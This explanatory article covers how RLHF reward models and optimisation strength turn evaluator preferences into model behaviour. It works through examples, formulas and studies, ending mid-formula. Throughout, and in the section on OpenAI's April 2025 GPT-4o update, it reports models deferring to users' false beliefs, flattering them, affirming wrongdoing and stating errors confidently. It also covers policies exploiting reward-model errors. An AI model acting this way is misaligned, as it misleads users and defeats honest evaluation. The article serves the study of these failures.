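# How reward-model errors and evaluator preferences shape the behaviour of models trained with RLHF

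## How RLHF turns comparisons between answers into a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it because qualities such as helpfulness or tact are hard to define with rules but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. They first train a reward model on the comparisons so that it can give any answer a single score. Then they train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well. The evaluators may be paid raters or ordinary users, and in much current practice they are other AI models.

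Evaluators' preferences can pass into the reward model and then into the model trained with it. A well-documented example is their preference against hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four sets of comparisons behind one openly available reward model and found that evaluators chose texts with phrases of doubt 9% less often than plain texts. The researchers then gave the reward model 183 short questions and replies about capital cities. Replies with plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. They also found that language models expressed doubt more often than emphatic certainty before RLHF, and that the reverse was true after it. When prompts asked public chat models to state their confidence, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

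The evaluators in these data disliked expressions of doubt, but they did not favour emphatic certainty, since they also chose plain texts over emphatic ones. A dislike of doubt is enough to make a model sound sure of itself, because people in a separate experiment relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. The finding that reward models share this dislike has held up well. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model tested favoured answers with high stated confidence. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge. The evidence is weakest for the last step, from the reward model to the trained model's behaviour, because the before-and-after comparison of the Llama 2 models spans other training besides RLHF.

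In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and their choices replaced the reward that a game or simulator would normally supply. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same method to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended it to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors compared the model's answers. Those who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, which supplied none, agreed 77.3% of the time.

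### From a prompt to a score

A model might give these two answers, adapted from Zhou and colleagues' experiments, to the prompt "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" Answer A, "The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville", is firm but wrong. Answer B, "I'm not certain, but maybe it's Port Vila", is hedged but right.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question about one country's capital with similar questions about other countries. Developers teach it to answer by training it to reproduce example answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 training prompts. Suppose that after this stage the model is equally likely to write A and B. This version becomes the reference policy, which stays fixed so that developers can measure how far later training moves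 the model from it.

Next comes the reward model. Evaluators see several answers to the same prompt and rank them. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine at a time, and a set of nine yields 36 pairs. Say that 100 evaluators compare A with B, nobody looks up the capital, and 60 choose A. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests:

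P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 0.41 gives the 60% in the example. Training adjusts the reward model to make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all pairs.

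The formula uses only the differences between answers' scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to the same prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy under the training objective. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, and it does not indicate that an answer is true.

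The label on each pair records which answer won, but not why. Because A and B differ in both firmness and correctness, a vote for A doesn't show which difference decided the choice, or whether the evaluator noticed the error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the winning answer is often not correct; it only has to beat the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong. Finer judgements also tend to get lost. Some early projects asked evaluators to rate how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced the rating to a win or a loss for training. Similarly, a 60–40 split produces the same score gap whether 60 people firmly preferred A or all 100 were wavering.

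Developers build the reward model from a language model, so it has some knowledge of its own. It may well contain the fact that Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu. But that fact will affect the score only to the extent that such facts helped predict which answers evaluators preferred in the training set.

### From a score to a policy

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this stage came with no human labels. Whatever the evaluators thought now reaches the policy only through the score. The objective is:

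maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, y is an answer it writes, E is the average over prompts and answers, and π_ref is the reference policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that π writes, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily that distance is penalised, so a lower β lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase reward. The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy may keep repeating a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still included it in 2026.

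This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Multiplying each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), then dividing by Z(x), gives the best policy, π_opt. Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible answers, so the resulting probabilities add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective can be rewritten as β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

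For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π_opt(A | x) / π_opt(B | x) = [π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x)] · exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β)

The reference policy was equally likely to write A and B, so the first factor is 1. With a score gap of 0.41 and β = 1, the second factor is about 1.5, so the trained policy writes Luganville and Port Vila in a ratio of about 3 to 2, which matches the evaluators' own odds. With a smaller β, the policy favours A more strongly than the evaluators did. The expression has no separate term for correctness, so correctness counts only as far as the reward tracks it.

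Training does not necessarily reach this solution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat it as an idealisation that algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, approximate when they run close to convergence on a flexible enough model. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value in their paper means stronger optimisation.) The formula also implies that an answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero. This rules out very little in practice, because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, which a high enough reward can raise.

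### Where the errors enter

Suppose the trained model tells users, without a hedge, that the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville, when it is Port Vila. The evaluators may have preferred confident answers like this one because they could not check them, or did not bother to, and the confident answers read better. High agreement between evaluators does not rule this out, because evaluators who share a preference will agree with each other. The evaluators' instructions also matter. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness when it collected InstructGPT's training data, but asked its contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reward model that reproduced every training choice perfectly would still have prioritised helpfulness.

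Even if the evaluators chose sensibly, the reward model may have learned their preferences incorrectly. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of evaluators in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other evaluators 69.6% of the time. People agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. But good average accuracy can hide a consistent mistake. In the hedging case, plain openings scored 5.89 points higher than hedged ones. If those scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, plain text should win 99.7% of the time, which is far more often than it did in the evaluators' choices. The comparison is rough, since the reward model scored opening phrases and the evaluators judged whole texts. Even so, a mild dislike in the data seems to have become a severe penalty in the score. A reward model can also make the opposite mistake and give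 the same score to two answers that differ in an important way.

The remaining possibility is that the policy now produces kinds of answers that the evaluators never judged and the reward model was never trained on. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved text from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and optimisation moves the policy away from such text. The policy might start to add, for example, that Luganville has been the seat of government since independence. If no evaluator had been asked to judge invented details of this sort, the reward model's score for the answer would be an extrapolation. Lambert mentions a cruder version, in which policies repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model, which is why Ouyang and colleagues describe their procedure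 as a loop.

Evaluators who check facts would help with the first problem but do little for the last, while a higher β does the reverse. Lambert, however, considers it an open question which errors cause the familiar habits of chat models, among which he lists flattery and uninformative hedging. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, so RLHF does not push every model towards firmness.

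### Other ways of using the comparisons

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. The system draws N answers from the reference policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. N takes the place of β, and a larger N means stronger selection. If the reward model scores Luganville above Port Vila, best-of-N will return Luganville whenever both are among the draws and no other answer scores higher.

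Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. Their starting point is the exact solution above, rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

When this goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, the Z(x) terms cancel because both answers belong to the same prompt. The formula then predicts the evaluators' choices using only the policy and the reference policy. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, making winners more likely relative to losers. DPO is much simpler to run because the policy does not have to write new answers during training. Evaluators' preferences still shape the policy, so the 60 votes for Luganville push it in the same direction as before.

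RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert divides the training that follows pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference training (RLHF, DPO and related methods) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right. He describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style. Developers often combine these methods. DeepSeek, for example, finished training its R1 reasoning model with checkable rewards for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general requests. Some developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt that an AI judge applies. Developers of the leading models have not made public how much of their preference data comes from people and how much from AI.

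When training uses several sources of reward, the r in the formulas becomes a weighted mixture, and the model's behaviour depends on the weights as well as the rewards themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became markedly more flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after launch. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users' liking for agreeable answers need not have changed for this to happen, because the update gave that liking more weight in the reward.

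## How optimisation enlarges a small difference in reward

The exact solution to the RLHF objective can be used to compare individual answers. It also gives the share of the trained policy's output that falls in a whole class of answers, such as decisive ones. Under this formula, a mild preference among evaluators can become a near-universal habit, even when the reward model has learned the preference correctly and the training algorithm has worked perfectly.

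### When a feature becomes more common

Let g(x, y) be 1 if answer y to prompt x has some feature and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g over a policy's answers is then the share of answers with the feature. Under the exact solution this share is E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] / Z(x), where Z(x) is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the reference policy's own average of g gives:

E_opt[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

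This is Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues, with β converted to the KL coefficient. Since Z(x) is always positive, the feature becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when answers with the feature tend to have larger weights exp(r/β) than answers without it. The right-hand side involves only the reference policy's answers, so researchers can calculate the change without training anything. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, reweighting them by their exponentiated rewards.

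The identity holds for any feature, including one that the reward model cannot detect. Suppose the reward model scores firm answers above hedged ones, whether or not they are right. If 50% of the reference policy's firm answers and 30% of its hedged answers are wrong, wrong answers have a higher average weight than right ones, so optimisation makes errors more common. If firm and hedged answers are wrong equally often, the covariance between weight and error is zero and the error rate does not change.

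For a yes-or-no feature the identity takes a simpler form. Let p be the feature's share under the reference policy, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) among answers that have it, and m₀ the average among those that don't:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x), where Z(x) = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the answers have the feature and zero when all or none do. Shapira and colleagues infer that a reference policy which is sure of its own answer, whatever the user thinks, is practically immune to this kind of drift. That is true under weak optimisation. Under strong optimisation it can fail, because Z(x) also depends on p. Rearranging the formula into odds makes this easier to see:

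p_opt / (1 − p_opt) = [p / (1 − p)] · (m₁ / m₀)

Rarity does not reduce the factor m₁/m₀, and a large enough factor overcomes any starting share above zero.

When β is large compared with the differences in reward, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the share of answers with the feature changes by about p(1 − p) times the reward gap, divided by β. The reward gap is the mean reward of answers with the feature minus the mean reward of those without it. Under weak optimisation, the sign of this gap therefore determines whether the feature spreads. As β falls, the share changes at a rate set by the covariance between feature and reward among the current policy's answers, so the gap among the reference policy's answers determines only the initial direction of change.

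### A 60–40 preference

Suppose evaluators choose the decisive answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. As in the Vanuatu example, the score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Other qualities also affect the score, but if they vary in the same way among decisive and hedged answers, they multiply m₁ and m₀ by the same factor, which cancels. Optimisation therefore multiplies the odds of a decisive answer by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5 to the power 1/β.

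| β | Growth in the odds | Decisive share, starting from 30% | Decisive share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 39% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 times | 49% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 58 times | 96% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 times | 99.9% | 97% |

At β = 1, the policy is decisive more often than the reference policy, but less often than the 60% rate at which evaluators preferred decisive answers. Its decisive share exceeds 60% only when β is below about 0.32. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy reproduces the evaluators' proportions only if β is 1 and the reference policy was equally likely to give either answer. Otherwise, the policy reflects both the evaluators' preference and the reference policy's tendencies. "Amplification" can therefore mean that a tendency is stronger than it was in the reference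 policy, or that it is stronger than the evaluators' choices would justify, and the first can happen without the second. Without a KL penalty, the size of the majority doesn't matter. In Xiao and colleagues' example, 51% of evaluators prefer one answer and 49% the other, and the optimal policy gives only the first.

The table also shows that being rare at the start does little to stop a style from becoming common. A style that begins at 1% reaches 50% at a β of about 0.09. One that begins at one in a million is ten thousand times rarer, but reaches 50% at a β of about 0.03, only three times lower. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the loss of variety in trained models to the way the objective turns linear differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. They note that with a coefficient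 of 0.001, the optimum is effectively a single solution.

If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio between their probabilities stays as it was in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reward model has a blind spot for correctness, so that an answer's reward does not depend on whether it is right. Suppose also that 40% of the reference policy's answers are wrong, among firm and hedged answers alike. Optimisation at β = 0.1 leaves the error rate at 40% but raises the share of firm answers from 30% to 96%, so answers that are both firm and wrong rise from 12% to 38% of the total. Users would see about three times as many confident errors, and a test of accuracy alone would not detect the increase.

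Removing the reference policy from the objective would stop its tendencies from carrying over to the trained model. Xiao and colleagues tried this with a penalty that makes the optimal policy match the reward model's preferences directly. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way produced text with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of more than 2,300, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Almost all possible strings are meaningless, and a reward model may not score them sensibly. A revised version used the reference policy only as a check on improbable text. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this version reduced the measured divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

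### Best-of-N depends on rank

Best-of-N sampling has an identity of its own. Let U(y) be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y. For y to win, the other N − 1 draws must all score no higher, which has probability U(y)^(N − 1), and y could have come up in any of the N draws. Selection therefore multiplies its original probability by N · U(y)^(N − 1), so that:

change in share = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N − 1))

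This is Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues, which assumes that no two draws tie for the highest score. Under that assumption, it describes the sampling procedure exactly, because the procedure involves no training that could fall short of the optimum.

The reward is used only to rank the N draws. If style alone decides the ranking and every decisive answer beats every hedged one, the system returns a hedged answer only when all N draws are hedged. If 30% of draws are decisive, the share of returned answers that are decisive is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51% for N = 2, 76% for N = 4 and 99.7% for N = 16. These shares are the same whether decisive answers score higher by 0.41 points or by 0.001. The calculation extends an example with two equally likely outputs in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

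However, style rarely decides the whole ranking, and the size of the reward gap matters again once other qualities affect it. Suppose scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the decisive group's mean is 0.41 higher. Best-of-four then raises the decisive share from 30% to only about 39%. In the exact solution for reinforcement learning, the spread cancels out because it is the same in both groups, so β = 0.1 still gives a decisive share of 96%.

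N also limits how far selection can move the output from the reference policy. Earlier work commonly gave the KL divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N − 1)/N, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. The bound is 0.64 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, whatever the rewards. With a fixed β, by contrast, the distance depends on how widely the scores are spread. A softer form of selection connects the two methods by picking among the draws at random, with odds proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), its output converges to the exact solution as the number of draws grows.

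### A few very high scores can reverse the direction

The sign of the gap in mean reward reliably predicts which kind of answer becomes more common only when optimisation is weak. As β falls, exp(r/β) gives more and more weight to the highest scores, and a few exceptional answers can outweigh a difference in means. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. In a numerical version, every decisive answer scores 0.41, while 99% of hedged answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 2, so decisive answers have the higher mean by 0.39. At β = 0.5 their share rises from 30% to 39%, as the gap would suggest. But below a β of about 0.38 their share drops below the initial 30%, and at β = 0.1 it is close to zero, because nearly every answer comes from the top-scoring 1% of hedged answers.

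Best-of-N shows the same reversal, but later. With four draws, the system will probably miss the exceptional answers, and the decisive share rises to 74%. The share falls back below 30% at about 170 draws. These results depend only on the exceptional answers ranking first, not on how far they outscore the others.

The reversal does not require such an extreme distribution. If scores are normally distributed in both groups, the logarithm of m₁/m₀ equals gap/β plus (s₁² − s₀²)/(2β²), where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations with and without the feature. As β falls, the second term grows faster than the first. For example, if decisive answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, hedged ones have a standard deviation of 1, and the gap is 0.41 in favour of decisiveness, the two terms cancel at β = 0.44, and below that value optimisation favours hedging. Similarly, training may increase flattery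 even when the reward model scores corrections higher on average, if a few flattering answers score extremely well. A measured gap is therefore weak evidence of what strong optimisation will do unless the distribution of scores is also reported.

If the reward model gives sufficiently extreme scores, the KL penalty no longer limits how much reward a policy can gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a policy raises the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t. Its mean reward rises by roughly c. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability grew, and with a heavy tail this shrinks towards zero as t increases. A policy can therefore gain an arbitrarily large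 reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero. Z(x) becomes infinite, so the exact solution no longer exists. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, the extra reward need not bring any extra quality.

The available evidence suggests that this is not the usual situation. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed, which means they had light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence and raise mean reward by a few hundredths of a point. However, they tested only two fairly small reward models, and a light-tailed reward does not strictly guarantee light-tailed errors. Capping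 the reward rules out the problem, but not the ordinary reversals described above.

### Rescaling the reward acts like changing β

Only the ratio r/β appears in the exact solution, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore produce different policies even if they rank every pair of answers identically. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, does not capture this difference. Rescaling does not affect best-of-N, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

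A reward model that learns the right preference with the wrong strength therefore makes optimisation stronger or weaker than its developers intended. At β = 1, a gap as large as the 5.89 points between plain and hedged openings in Zhou and colleagues' study multiplies the odds by about 360, which raises a style's probability from 30% to 99%. In a mixed reward, doubling the weight on one component, such as users' clicks, doubles its contribution to the gap and squares the factor by which it multiplies the odds.

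Developers often normalise rewards, which changes the effective β again. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation s has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and using a coefficient of β·s. With a nominal β of 0.1 and the original gap of 0.41, the decisive share goes from 30% to 62% if s is 3, and to 99.9% if s is 0.5. Readers can therefore learn little about the strength of optimisation from a published β unless the scale of the rewards is also reported.

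### From the ideal solution to a training run

These calculations assume an exact optimum and a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons, and real training provides neither. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to separate the causes of a trained model's excess concentration on a few answers. Part of it can come from the objective, and the rest from limited data, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation. More data may remove the rest, under suitable conditions, but not the part that comes from the objective.

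Limited data can cause errors in the estimated reward gap, and the exponential enlarges those errors too. If evaluators prefer a style 60% of the time, the correct gap is about 0.41. An estimate of 0.3 or 0.5 would correspond to a preference rate of 57% or 62%. At β = 0.1, a style that starts in 1% of responses would then end up in 17% or 60% of them, compared with 37% under the correct gap.

A short training run may stop well before the optimum. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models answers as two classes and finds that the KL penalty pulls the log-odds back towards their starting value at a rate of β times the distance moved. If the reward pushes the log-odds away from that value at a constant rate equal to the gap, the two forces balance at a distance of gap/β, which matches the exact solution. Early in the run the pull is weak, so the amount of training matters more than β. Stopping early can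 therefore limit a bias, though Xiao and colleagues stress that the policy is still moving towards the same biased target.

The reward model also affects how quickly the policy moves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them accurately. In the paper's experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model sometimes gave better results than the true reward because it separated the answers more widely. Rare styles are also harder to learn because the policy learns from the answers it samples. With eight samples per prompt, a style that makes up 1% of answers appears for about 8% of prompts, while a one-in-a-million style will hardly ever appear. For very rare behaviour, the formula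 therefore predicts where training would end, but an ordinary run may never find the behaviour.

Limited capacity can instead make the policy narrower than the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that cannot represent the optimal distribution. When β is small, a gain in reward outweighs almost any loss of similarity to the reference policy, and the best distribution these models can represent may be one that repeats a few successful answers. The paper's prediction is qualitative and doesn't include an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

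Developers may also train in several rounds, using each round's result as the next reference policy. If the reward stays the same, the effects multiply. In theory, two rounds at β = 0.5 have the same optimum as one round at 0.25, and they raise the decisive share from 30% to 49% and then to 68%. This equivalence does not fully hold in real training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resetting the reference policy with keeping it fixed and lowering β on a matching schedule. Lowering β worked better than keeping it constant but less well than resetting the reference policy. The paper attributes this to the resets keeping the policy close to answers that the reward model still scored accurately.

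## The view that models learn what evaluators prefer: the case of deference

So far we have taken the difference in reward between two kinds of answer as given. The simplest explanation for it is that evaluators like some feature of answers, the reward model learns how much they like it, and optimisation makes the feature common. Of the behaviours this might explain, it fits deference best. A deferential model endorses the user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong, which most researchers call sycophancy.

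In its strongest form, the view is that deference is a property of people's preferences. A reward model that scores an agreeable falsehood above an unwelcome correction has made no modelling error if evaluators would have chosen the same way. A larger reward model, or more comparisons from the same evaluators, would then preserve the behaviour or even strengthen it. Shapira and colleagues take nearly this position. They would call a proof-checking program badly specified if it gave extra reward for agreeing with the user, but when a reward model fitted to people's choices does the same, they treat it as a statistical trace of those choices. They conclude that deference is a feature of the preferences, not a failure of reward modelling. However, their proof concerns an idealised reward model with unlimited data, so it does not establish how much error a real one adds.

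### What evaluators choose

If the view is right, evaluators' choices should show a preference for deference before anyone trains a model on them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first tested for deference in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

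To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public set of comparisons Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these labels, which gives each feature a weight with the others held fixed. The regression was right on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model fitted to the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer they preferred, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

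No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Such a small effect does not count against the view, because a 56–44 preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, and in the exact solution at β = 0.1, a gap of that size raises a feature's share from 30% of answers to 83%. A better objection is that the regression controls only for the 23 features GPT-4 labelled, so something else could explain part of the apparent preference for agreement.

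Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether a reward model scores agreeing with a user above correcting them. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The agreeing answer was the one an earlier reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples, so it was about as persuasive as they could make it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

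The 95% figure may overstate the reward model's preference for agreement. The bare corrections gave no details, so the model may have been responding to explanation and polish as much as to agreement. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, which Sharma and colleagues also gave to people, with five crowdworkers judging each pair without internet access. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. People and the reward model therefore had trouble with the same kind of question, as we would expect if the reward model had accurately learned people's preferences.

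Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on deference. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback became more common, and so did analyses that repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model, starting from a version of Claude 1.3, reduced the repeated mistakes. In another test, the researchers told the sampled model to agree with users. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer the reward model chose from 4,096 was still deferential about 75% of the time, against about 25% when an ideal judge that always favours the truth chose.

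The researchers also put a short exchange in front of each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With this addition, the same reward model consistently selected less deferential answers, so it must have been able to distinguish at least some of the agreeable answers from the true ones. It gave that difference less weight in ordinary conversations, which suggests that it had learned what evaluators usually reward.

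### What users like

Chat models may be more likely to defer when people ask whether they behaved well than when people hold misconceptions about facts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions about users' behaviour in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Across the models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

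They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a model that either affirmed them or did not. Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. The affirmed participants were also more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

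One experiment varied the tone of replies separately from their content. Warm, human-sounding replies and neutral, machine-like ones received similar ratings, and affirming replies were rated higher in either tone. In this setting, ratings depended more on what the reply said about the user's conduct than on how friendly it sounded.

The preference these results show is not quite the one that RLHF uses, because each participant saw one kind of reply, whereas an evaluator sees several side by side. A person who reads a criticism next to an endorsement may reconsider. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took attempts at neutral replies as approval. Without one, the ratings can't separate a liking for affirmation from a dislike of criticism. However, the experiments come close to what happens when a company asks users to give a thumbs up or down after reading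 a single answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards for GPT-4o and noticed the model's deference only after launch. Its account is the most detailed public record of such a case.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and had released five major updates to it in ChatGPT by April 2025. The candidate changes for the next update included better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward's influence enough to make the model more deferential.

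A small change in weights can do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores deferential answers 0.1 lower than others and the click-based reward scores them 0.5 higher. If the click-based reward has a weight of 0.1, deferential answers score 0.05 lower overall, and at β = 0.1 training reduces them from 30% to 21% of answers. With a weight of 0.3, they score 0.05 higher overall, and training increases them from 30% to 41%. OpenAI has not said what its weights were or what the primary reward consisted of.

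Before launch, results looked good on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour, and in an A/B test, where the company gave a small share of users the new model and compared their feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged deference, and OpenAI had no deployment test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users in the A/B test liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

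The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to test for deference before deployment.

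The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and part of the training had optimised for what users liked, so a good result was to be expected whether or not the model had become deferential. This fits the view, since the update satisfied the preference that OpenAI had measured, and OpenAI withdrew it for reasons the measurement did not cover. But the episode is weak evidence about causes, because OpenAI did not publish a version of the model trained without the clicks, and it mentions that memory made deference worse in some cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) shows that memory-like context can have such an effect without any retraining. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average.

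### From choices to a reward gap

Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt, and the reference policy's answers either agree with it or correct it. Evaluators' preference for agreement can create a gap in reward between these two groups only through comparisons that include one answer from each. A comparison between two agreeing answers helps the reward model rank agreeing answers against each other, but it carries no information about whether agreement beats correction. The same is true of a comparison between two corrections.

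Shapira and colleagues summarise the mixed pairs in one number:

B(x) = E[log(P(a preferred to c) / P(c preferred to a))]

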